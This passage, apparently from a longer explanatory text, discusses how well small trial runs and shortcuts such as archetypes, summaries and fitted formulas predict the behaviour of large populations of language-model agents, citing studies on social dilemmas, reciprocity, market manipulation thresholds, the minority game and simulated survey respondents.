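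The formula for repeated chances also does not account for memory. It multiplies probabilities as if each decision were independent of the last, but an agent that remembers declining a post may decline it again to be consistent. The forecaster then needs a response for each possible history. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated 558 agents who each saw a user profile, popularity counts and their own eight most recent interactions. Even if each interaction were only a yes or a no, there would be 256 possible histories, and a table of two million queries would grow to about 500 million for every profile.

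## Small trial runs of social dilemmas

When a table of responses to every possible history is impractical, a forecaster can instead run a small group of agents and watch what happens. Developers might do this before releasing an assistant to thousands of users, partly to check whether the agents cooperate. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all of them do. In the naming game, small trials sometimes pointed to the wrong word because collective bias had more effect in larger groups. In social dilemmas, the incentives themselves usually change with group size.

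### Three dilemmas in groups of 4 to 256

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in words and then turn them into short programs. Running a program takes no further calls to the model, so the researchers could test groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one.

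Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the round before.

- **Public goods.** Each player contributes one unit or keeps it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- **Collective risk.** Contributing costs one unit. If at least half the players contribute, everybody receives 2.
- **Common pool.** Players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, and can take a restrained amount or twice as much. The stock recovers fully if all are restrained, but one round in which nobody is restrained destroys a full stock for good.

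Willis and colleagues measured welfare on a scale from 0 per cent, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100 per cent, the highest. In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, even a group with only collective strategies reached just 50 per cent. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies kept welfare high at every size. A developer who tested each model only in groups of four would have approved all three and missed Gemini's lower welfare in large groups.

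In another small test, Willis and colleagues ran every program against all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' play in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the common-pool game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated 33 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude's and 67 per cent for GPT's. Four cooperative agents playing together produce very few of these histories, so such a trial gives little evidence of how they would behave in the others.

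The researchers also simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In each generation, the users' agents play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with one other random user, and is more likely to copy that user's choice if it earned more. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 generations:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing the collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users choosing the collective attitude, groups of 64 |
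|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the collective-risk game, welfare is lowest when the group just misses the target, because the contributors have wasted their units. A group of 64 scores 24 per cent if nobody contributes, so the groups that scored 23 per cent did no better than if everyone had defected. The exact figures depend on how strongly users favour higher payoffs when they copy, but larger groups had a greater risk of poor outcomes at all three strengths the researchers tried.

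Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only collective agents, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If 40 per cent of users choose the collective attitude, about one in 39 groups of four contains only collective agents, but for a group of 64 the chance is practically zero.

Incentives also change with group size. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four, but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. A four-player trial can't reproduce the smaller return, because contributions would have to be multiplied by 0.125, and contributing would then no longer benefit the group. In the common-pool game, one greedy player among restrained ones lowers the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of four and by 0.8 per cent in a group of 64. The strategies react mostly to the stock, so a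 single defector barely affects them in the larger group.

### Group size and population size

Since the 512 users stayed the same, the table shows the effect of group size alone. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the groups at six and changed the population instead. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the six players don't raise 120 units in total, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

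Within one group, whoever contributes less always has the higher expected payoff, because all six members face the same risk of catastrophe. If the whole population is a single group, copying the best earner therefore favours the smallest contributor, even when that ruins the group. In a population of 30 that mixes at random, agents also compare themselves with members of other groups. With p = 0.9, members of a group that contribute equally keep 20 units each, while members of a group that contributes nothing expect to keep 4. When the risk was moderate or high, selection in the population of 30 favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share, so the small trial was too pessimistic about cooperation.

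Huynh and colleagues also found that a successful trial may reveal little about how agents respond to incentives. Four of their five models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. In groups where everybody otherwise gave exactly a fair share, one agent skipping the last round left the pool at 118, and the group failed.

How people cope with larger groups is also an unreliable guide to how agents will. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares people and language models in a game with no conflict of interest, where players adjust their guesses using only feedback on the group as a whole. Both did worse in larger groups, but the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people, especially in larger groups, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate,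 but no language-model agent did this.

### Cooperation that depends on meeting again

Agents can sustain cooperation by helping a partner only if that partner helped last time, but defectors lose help this way only if they meet the same partners again. *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) simulates this with rule-based agents paired at random. In each meeting, an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 3. About half the agents start as reciprocators, who cooperate unless they remember that this partner defected last time, and the rest always defect. An agent remembers its last 20 meetings. After every 50 rounds, agents tend to switch to the strategy that earned more.

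With N agents, the chance of meeting one particular agent in a given round is 1/(N − 1). Once an agent has had 20 meetings, the chance that its next partner is somebody it remembers is

1 − (1 − 1/(N−1))^20

| Agents (N) | Chance of meeting one particular agent in a round | Chance of remembering the next partner after 20 meetings | The same chance, averaged over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 66% | 55% |
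| 40 | 2.6% | 41% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.6% |

The last column is lower because we assume that memories start empty in each period of 50 rounds.

We can work out how much memory cooperation needs. Let r be the probability that an agent remembers its partner and x the share of reciprocators. Two reciprocators always help each other, and each gains 3 − 1 = 2. A reciprocator who meets a defector pays 1 if it doesn't remember the partner and nothing if it does. The average payoffs per meeting are

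reciprocator: 2x − (1 − x)(1 − r)

defector: 3x(1 − r)

Reciprocators earn more if 2xr > 1 − r. When they make up half the population, r must therefore be above one half. With 20 agents r is 55 per cent, so reciprocity spreads. With 40 agents r is just under a third, and defectors would earn more even if almost everybody else reciprocated. By this calculation, reciprocity stops spreading from half the population at about 23 agents. In the simulations, cooperation collapsed somewhere between 20 and 40.

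A trial with 20 agents would therefore show cooperation that disappears in a population of 40, although the agents follow the same rules. Cooperation returned when Wu and Xiao gave agents fixed partners. On a ring where each agent meets only its two neighbours and copies whichever agent does best, a minority of cooperators survived at every size from 10 to 100,000 agents.

### Predicting which mechanisms survive growth

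Wu and Xiao turned this reasoning into a procedure for forecasting, before a large run, whether a social mechanism will still work. For each route by which the mechanism can affect a decision, they obtain two quantities in advance: q, the share of decisions it reaches in a population of N, and Δ, how much it changes behaviour when it does. The predicted effect is

effect = Σ q(N) × Δ, summed over the routes

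plus a term for interactions between routes. The researcher can often calculate q from the program that runs the society. For language models, Δ has to come from tests of single decisions. If any Δ is unknown, the procedure gives no overall forecast.

Gossip can affect helping much less in a large population than in a small trial run. Suppose agents help their partners 65 per cent of the time on average, and an agent that has heard a bad report about its partner cuts this by four fifths, or 52 percentage points. A victim tells four random others, and reports fade with time. In a simulation with 10 agents, a report was available at 75 per cent of decisions, so the predicted effect was 0.75 × 52 = 39 points, and the measured effect was 38.7. With 1,000 agents, a report was available at only 1.3 per cent of decisions, and the predicted and measured effects were both 0.7 points. A public record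 that every agent could read kept the effect at about 48 points at every population size.

The population size at which gossip fails should be proportional to the number of agents who hear each report times how long they remember it. This prediction held when agents could store any number of reports. It failed in Wu and Xiao's first test, where agents could store only 20, probably because new reports replaced old ones.

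In tests of language models, an agent decided whether to give a credit to a partner. A single report that the partner had kept its credit earlier stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from giving. The stated size of the population made no detectable difference when the prompt gave only the number of participants who had complained, but it mattered when the prompt also gave the percentage, since three complaints are 37.5 per cent of 8 participants but 0.3 per cent of 1,000. A small trial can thus mislead just because of how the prompt presents a number.

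The procedure's record is mixed. On a public library of programs for repeated games, all 20 predictions were exactly right, but the library is deterministic, so this checks the arithmetic more than the forecasting. For another published model, the procedure predicted the right kind of collapse but at a population 2 to 2.5 times too small. Wu and Xiao also predicted that DeepSeek would give 40 per cent of the time with a stated population of 40 and 68 per cent with 200. The measured rates were 50 and 71 per cent. They wrongly predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would ignore the stated population. The model almost always gave when the complaints came from 12.5 per cent of participants or fewer, and never gave when they came from 62.5 per cent.

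Absolute levels were also unstable. One model's rate of giving without any information rose from about 60 to 93 per cent within days, although the model name stayed the same. Wu and Xiao recorded their predictions before the runs, but only internally. The procedure therefore seems more useful for choosing which population sizes to test than for finding the exact size at which cooperation fails.

Itkin instead replaces the agents with a formula of 2 to 12 parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand model answers, and runs the formula for any number of agents. When all agents react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, the formula's error falls as 1/√N. When each agent sees its own noisy version of the figure, the error can stop falling as agents are added, for the same reason that averaging the traders' orders before squaring them gave the wrong value for the harm. In a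 simulated economy, the error in the share of people who work stayed at about 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, so a small run can reveal this kind of error.

### How many harmful agents a market can bear

A developer also needs to know how many bad agents a population can tolerate. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which some agents spread false information to push up the price of an asset and then sell it. The other agents talked over a social network and traded for 30 days. The market counted as collapsed if, on the same day, the harmful messages spread widely and either prices were badly distorted or liquidity was under severe stress.

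With 100 agents, the market collapsed half the time when 4.7 per cent of them, about 5 agents, were harmful. With 2,000 agents, this critical share was only 2.2 per cent, or 44 agents. A constant critical share would have meant 94 harmful agents, and a constant critical number would have meant 5. Over the six sizes tested, the critical share was roughly proportional to N^(−0.22) and the critical number to N^0.78, where N is the total number of agents. Fitting a rule like this to several sizes to predict others is called finite-size scaling.

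A trial market of 100 agents would usually survive if 3 per cent of them were harmful, but the same share would usually bring down a market of 2,000. If the trend continued beyond the tested sizes, about 1.5 per cent would be enough to endanger a market of 10,000 trading programs. A random sample of 200 from that market would contain about three harmful programs on average and none one time in twenty, so it could hardly distinguish a safe market from a dangerous one.

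The same number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger market. Below the point of collapse, doubling the population nearly halved the damage, and damage fell whether or not the market's liquidity grew with the population. Doubling the average number of links in the network lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, but making agents follow social information more closely barely changed it.

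This evidence is weaker for populations of language models, because only a few of the agents are language models and the rest follow simple rules. In a version without any language models, the critical share fell similarly, from 4.75 per cent with 100 agents to 3 per cent with 1,000. The pattern also did not always hold. When the harmful agents traded with themselves to fake a high volume, the market never collapsed, even with 12 per cent harmful, the highest share Zhang and colleagues tried.

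### The minority game

In reciprocity, the outcome depended on how many meetings an agent remembers relative to the size of the population. Physicists had found that a similar ratio matters in repeated rounds of the minority game, in which the smaller of two sides wins. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo gave each agent two random strategies. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for each of the 2^m possible records of the last m winning sides. Each agent uses whichever of its two tables would have done better so far.

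The average attendance on each side is close to half, so the interesting quantity is its variance. A small variance means that the sides are nearly equal and many agents win. Savit and colleagues found that the variance divided by N depends, to a good approximation, only on

2^m / N

Moro's review *The Minority Game* plots results for five populations of 101 to 701 agents, and they all fall on one curve. When the ratio is large, the agents do about as well as if they tossed coins. They do better than that when the ratio is about one half, and much worse when it is small.

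A small ratio causes crowding. Suppose a record appears for the first time and side 1 wins. The next time it appears, agents favour tables that give "side 1" for that record. About three quarters of agents have at least one such table, so most agents choose side 1 and lose. This happens repeatedly when there are many agents and few possible records.

A small run can predict a large one if the ratio of 2^memory to the number of agents is the same in both. A trial with 101 agents and a memory of 6 has a ratio of 64/101 = 0.63, which is close to the best value. If a developer then deploys 10,001 agents with the same memory, the ratio falls to 0.006 and the agents crowd. Keeping the ratio at 0.63 with about 6,460 agents, 64 times as many as in the trial, requires a memory of 12, because 2^12 is 64 times 2^6. The typical swing in attendance is then eight times as large in number of agents, but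 an eighth as large as a share of the population.

Deep in the crowded regime, the trial's ratio no longer needs to match the full population's. *Decision Making, Strategy dynamics, and Crowd Formation in Agent-based models* (Chan, Hui and Johnson, 2005) shows that the swing, as a share of the population, depends only on the memory there. For a memory of 1, the paper's formula gives a swing of about 16 percentage points with either 129 or 4,097 agents. A trial with 129 agents would therefore predict the swing for 4,097 well, but a trial with three agents and the same memory has a ratio of 0.67 and would not show the crowding.

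## A simulated city in which a few agents answer for millions

AgentTorch, a simulation framework from the MIT Media Lab, keeps the population at full size instead of shrinking it as a trial run does, and queries the language model far less often. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used it to simulate the COVID-19 pandemic in New York City with 8.4 million agents, about one for each resident.

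### One prompt for each kind of person

If a decision depends only on age group and sex, two agents who match on both would give the model the same prompt. Chopra and colleagues call each distinct combination of traits an archetype. They use archetypes as follows:

1. Build the population from census data. Each agent has an age, sex, income, occupation, household and location, and a network of contacts at home, at work and elsewhere.
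2. Write one prompt per archetype, giving its traits, the number of new cases nearby, how long the pandemic has lasted and any stimulus payment. Ask the model, here GPT-3.5, whether this person would isolate at home, yes or no. A similar prompt asks about going to work.
3. Repeat the query M times. The share of yes answers estimates the archetype's probability p of saying yes.
4. Let every agent in the archetype draw its own action with probability p.
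5. Work out who infects whom. An agent's risk rises with the share of its contacts who are infected and not isolating. The new case numbers go into the next prompts.

The number of queries per step is archetypes × decisions × answers per archetype. With 100 archetypes, two decisions and ten answers, that is 2,000 queries. If each of 8.4 million agents made both decisions itself, the total would be 16.8 million. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) puts the cost of simulating behaviour for that many agents over 90 steps at $500. In that version, the number of archetypes can change during a run, and agents can move between them, for example when they lose a job.

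Because the prompts use the simulation's own case numbers, a forecaster can simulate the city's future or a different version of its past. Chopra and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the Delta wave had come later, when people were tired of restrictions, by adding weeks to the pandemic length stated in the prompt. Fewer agents isolated, and the same virus produced a larger wave.

### How well the city matched New York

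Chopra and colleagues first tested the simulation on employment between December 2020 and March 2021, using 100 archetypes. They compared changes in the share of agents going to work with official figures for each borough. The correlation rose as the prompts included more about the pandemic and stimulus payments, and was very high in three of the five boroughs, where about five million people live. But the official figures are monthly, so each correlation is based on about four pairs of values. Two unrelated series of four values have a correlation above 0.8 about one time in ten.

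They then compared three kinds of simulation on data held back from fitting, 16 weeks of infections and 80 weeks of unemployment. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Simulation | Unemployment | COVID-19 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million agents, 100 archetypes | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million agents, random behaviour without a language model | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 100 agents, each querying the model itself, results scaled up | 57.0 | 4,312 |

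Chopra and colleagues conclude that a simulation needs both adaptive agents and the full population. The last row supports the need for the full population better than it tests individual agents. If 0.5 per cent of the city is infected, a group of 100 contains nobody infected about 61 per cent of the time, and each infected agent represents 84,000 people. Chance therefore mostly determines the course of an epidemic in such a group, however well each agent decides.

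A good fit also doesn't show that the agents behave like New Yorkers, because Chopra and colleagues fitted the contact rate to the data. Suppose 40 per cent of people really isolate but the model makes 80 per cent isolate. Fitting can hide the mistake by tripling the contact rate, since 3 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.6. If a new policy persuades another 10 per cent of people to isolate, real transmission falls by a sixth (from 0.6 to 0.5), but simulated transmission falls by half (from 0.6 to 0.3).

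### A million separate choices or twenty shared ones

Step 4 of the procedure matters more than it seems to. Take a million agents in 20 equal archetypes, and let every archetype have p = 1/2. If each agent draws separately, the population share has a standard deviation of

√(0.25 / 1,000,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

If each archetype makes a single draw that all its 50,000 members follow, there are only 20 random choices, and the standard deviation is

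√(0.25 / 20) = 0.112, or 11 percentage points

Every agent says yes half the time in both cases, but by Kish's formula for effective sample size, the million agents in the second case count as 20 independent ones.

A simulator makes shared draws by accident if it asks the model once per archetype and copies the answer to everybody. That creates swings that a population of separate agents would not have. The opposite mistake is to draw separately when the real agents share something the prompt leaves out, such as an employer that closes. The correlation doesn't have to be strong to matter:

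| Correlation between members of the same archetype | Typical swing in the population share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 11 |

Conversation can also make agents' answers depend on one another. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted more than those of copies that had not talked, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group should count as one observation.

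Separate draws also hide the error in p itself. With M answers from each of the 20 archetypes, the typical error in the forecast share is √(0.25/(20M)), which is 3.5 points for ten answers per archetype and 1.1 points for a hundred. If the forecaster estimates the probabilities once and then runs the simulation many times, the share will vary by only 0.05 points between runs, so the forecast will look far more certain than it is. Reducing the real error to 0.05 points would take 50,000 answers per archetype, or one for every agent.

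The sample size here is the number of answers from the model, so adding simulated agents doesn't increase it. For a margin of three points at 95 per cent confidence, the forecaster needs 1,067 answers in total, the same as in an ordinary poll, or about 54 per archetype. Fewer are needed if the archetypes differ. If half of them say yes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, then 384 answers are enough, because each archetype's answers vary less. Where the model's owner allows it, the forecaster could avoid this sampling error altogether by reading the probability of "yes" from inside the model, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game.

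More answers don't correct for differences within an archetype that the prompt leaves out. Suppose that half the people in one archetype always isolate and half never do. If each simulated agent isolates with probability 1/2, drawn independently every week, the share isolating is right each week, but the agents who isolate change from week to week. After ten weeks, 99.9 per cent of the simulated agents have been out at least once, compared with half of the real people. This is a serious error in a forecast of how many people eventually catch a disease. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that archetypes may miss differences between individuals.

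### A summary in place of the other agents

Archetypes reduce the number of queries, while *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method for simulating reactions on social media, reduces how much each agent has to read. It applies the mean-field approximation using a short text summary of what the population is doing. Agents act in successive batches. After each batch, one language model rewrites the summary, and another writes each new agent's post from that agent's profile and the summary. The method still needs one query per agent, plus one summary per batch.

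They tested the method on events from the Chinese social network Weibo, starting each simulation with some real posts. A separate model classified the real and simulated posts by sentiment, stance and similar features, and Mi and colleagues measured the relative entropy between the two distributions, so lower is better. These are the results with Qwen2-1.5B, a small model:

| What each agent sees besides its own profile and the topic | Relative entropy |
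|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 |
| The most recent posts | 1.28 |
| The most popular posts | 1.29 |
| The running summary | 0.65 |
| The running summary, after training both models on real data | 0.51 |

Showing agents a handful of recent or popular posts was worse than giving them no information about the others. Those posts are a small, unrepresentative sample, and agents who copy them reinforce whatever the sample happened to contain. A summary can also mislead agents, because every agent in a batch reads the same one. If the model that writes it exaggerates how angry people are, the error affects the whole batch, as in the shared draw.

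Forecasts of how a rumour would spread became more accurate when they started later. Starting at step 70, MF-LLM predicted a rumour share of 0.645, and the real share was 0.643. Mi and colleagues report that small early errors can build up over a long simulation.

### Small models that replace the language model

A forecaster can also stop querying the language model once it has supplied enough examples. Itkin's formulas with 2 to 12 parameters work this way. In Light Society, another system of this kind, small neural networks imitate the model's decisions. In tests on a network of 10,000 agents, these imitations replaced anywhere from none to all of the model's decisions.

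A replacement is usually trained to predict single decisions. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested whether being good at this also makes it good at predicting the path of a whole group. He reanalysed 9,455 of the simulations that El and colleagues had published for *Physics of Agents*, each with 32 agents answering a question over eight rounds. He fitted formulas that predicted an agent's next opinion from its present and initial opinions. Some also used the group's average opinion, others the opinions of the agent's contacts, and others earlier rounds as well.

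Itkin scored each formula in two ways on 18 questions he had kept out of the fitting. The first score, log loss, measures how well the formula predicts an agent's next recorded opinion. It is the average of −ln(probability the formula gave to the recorded opinion), so lower is better. For the second score, the formula started from the initial opinions and generated all eight rounds itself, 200 times. Itkin compared the resulting average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the real one.

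Adding the contacts' opinions improved the prediction of single decisions for every model and type of question. It also improved the group forecast on new questions, but only by 0.03 on average. When he changed both the questions and the networks, predictions of single decisions still improved, but the gain in the group forecast was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding earlier rounds slightly improved predictions of single decisions and made no detectable difference to the group forecast.

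In one case the two rankings were exactly opposite. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions of opinion, with new questions and networks:

| The formula uses the agent's own opinions and | Log loss, single decisions | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| the group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| the group's average and the contacts' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

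Itkin picked this case out after seeing the results, and it covers only six questions, so it doesn't show what usually happens. Errors were sometimes large in other cases too. For Qwen on questions with a right answer, the formula that used contacts' opinions missed the average opinion by about 0.49, equivalent to an error of about 25 percentage points in the share of agents on each side.

One reason for the gap is that the formula has to work on its own output. A formula that slightly overstates how readily agents follow others does little harm when it predicts one recorded step, but over eight rounds it can push the whole group to one side. Another reason is the independence assumption, which Itkin sets out with a standard identity:

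error in the joint prediction = dependence among the agents' next choices + sum of the errors in each agent's probabilities

Both kinds of error are relative entropies, and the dependence is zero if the agents choose independently given their history. Training on single decisions reduces only the second term. In the city of 20 archetypes with shared draws, a replacement that gives every agent a probability of one half makes the second term zero. It would still forecast a share within about 0.1 points of 50 per cent, while the real share is typically 11 points away from 50.

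The joint errors add up over rounds, and Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a limit on the error in any average. Guaranteeing the share of a 32-agent group to within five percentage points over eight rounds requires a total of at most 0.005, or about 0.00002 for each of the 256 decisions. That is too small to verify with a few thousand simulations. The guarantee is therefore useless in practice, and a forecaster has to test the group forecast directly.

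Itkin also ran new groups of 16 to 128 agents for three rounds. The error of the group forecast did not fall consistently as groups grew, and knowing the contacts' opinions gave no clear advantage with either of the two models he ran locally. One difficulty was that, for nine of the 23 combinations of model and question he could fit, every next answer in the training runs was the same, so those runs contained no information about how agents influence one another. A developer who collects examples from a small group that agrees at once will have the same problem.

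In a further test on 24 new statements, observing the first three rounds helped Itkin forecast one model's groups. But a simpler two-state model fitted to those rounds did better than the network formula with an adjusted constant. Observing the start of the actual run seems to help more than fitting a detailed formula to other runs, which is consistent with the rumour forecasts of Mi and colleagues.

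### Predicting agents and predicting people

These shortcuts serve two purposes. If the population consists of language-model agents, the model's answers measure the agents themselves. A regulator overseeing ten thousand trading programs that run one known model on a few kinds of prompt could query the model with each kind and get a more accurate estimate with more answers, as long as the prompts match the real ones.

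The New York simulation is about people, and more queries only give a more precise estimate of the model's answers, which may differ from what people would do. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reviews the evidence on simulated survey respondents. The most encouraging result comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent for each person. The agents matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

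The Twin-2K-500 project also built simulated twins of real survey respondents. The twins' answers scored 0.717 for accuracy, 88 per cent of the limit set by how consistently people answer, but varied much less than the real people's. In a large follow-up with the same people and new material, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers were closer to the population average. When Wang and colleagues gave models a demographic identity, the answers similarly made each group look uniform, and often reflected what outsiders think of the group. This flattening is a direct problem for archetypes, because their prompts begin with a person's sex and age.

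The usual accuracy score can miss the loss of variation. It is

1 − (average distance between predicted and real answers) / (range of the scale)

Suppose half the people answer 2 on a five-point scale and half answer 4. A simulator that always answers 3 scores 0.75, even though nobody gave that answer. A simulator that answers 2 or 4 at random also scores 0.75, although it reproduces the population's distribution of answers exactly. Dahiya, whose company builds simulated audiences, reports a median score of 0.775 for a system that trains a separate model on each of 400 clusters of similar people. That score doesn't show whether the system reproduces the distribution of answers either, and the system's answers leaned towards the positive end of the scale by an average of 0.44 of a step.

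More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. With the running summary but no extra training, relative entropy in the Weibo tests was 1.65 for GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Mi and colleagues found that the larger models' agents gave very similar answers. Dahiya attributes such uniformity to the training that turns a language model into an agreeable assistant.

Reduced variation barely affects a forecast of an average, but it can make a forecast of a cascade badly wrong. If simulated residents of Granovetter's city had the right average threshold but a spread of 10 points instead of 12.5, the forecast would drop from almost everyone rioting to fewer than one person in a hundred.
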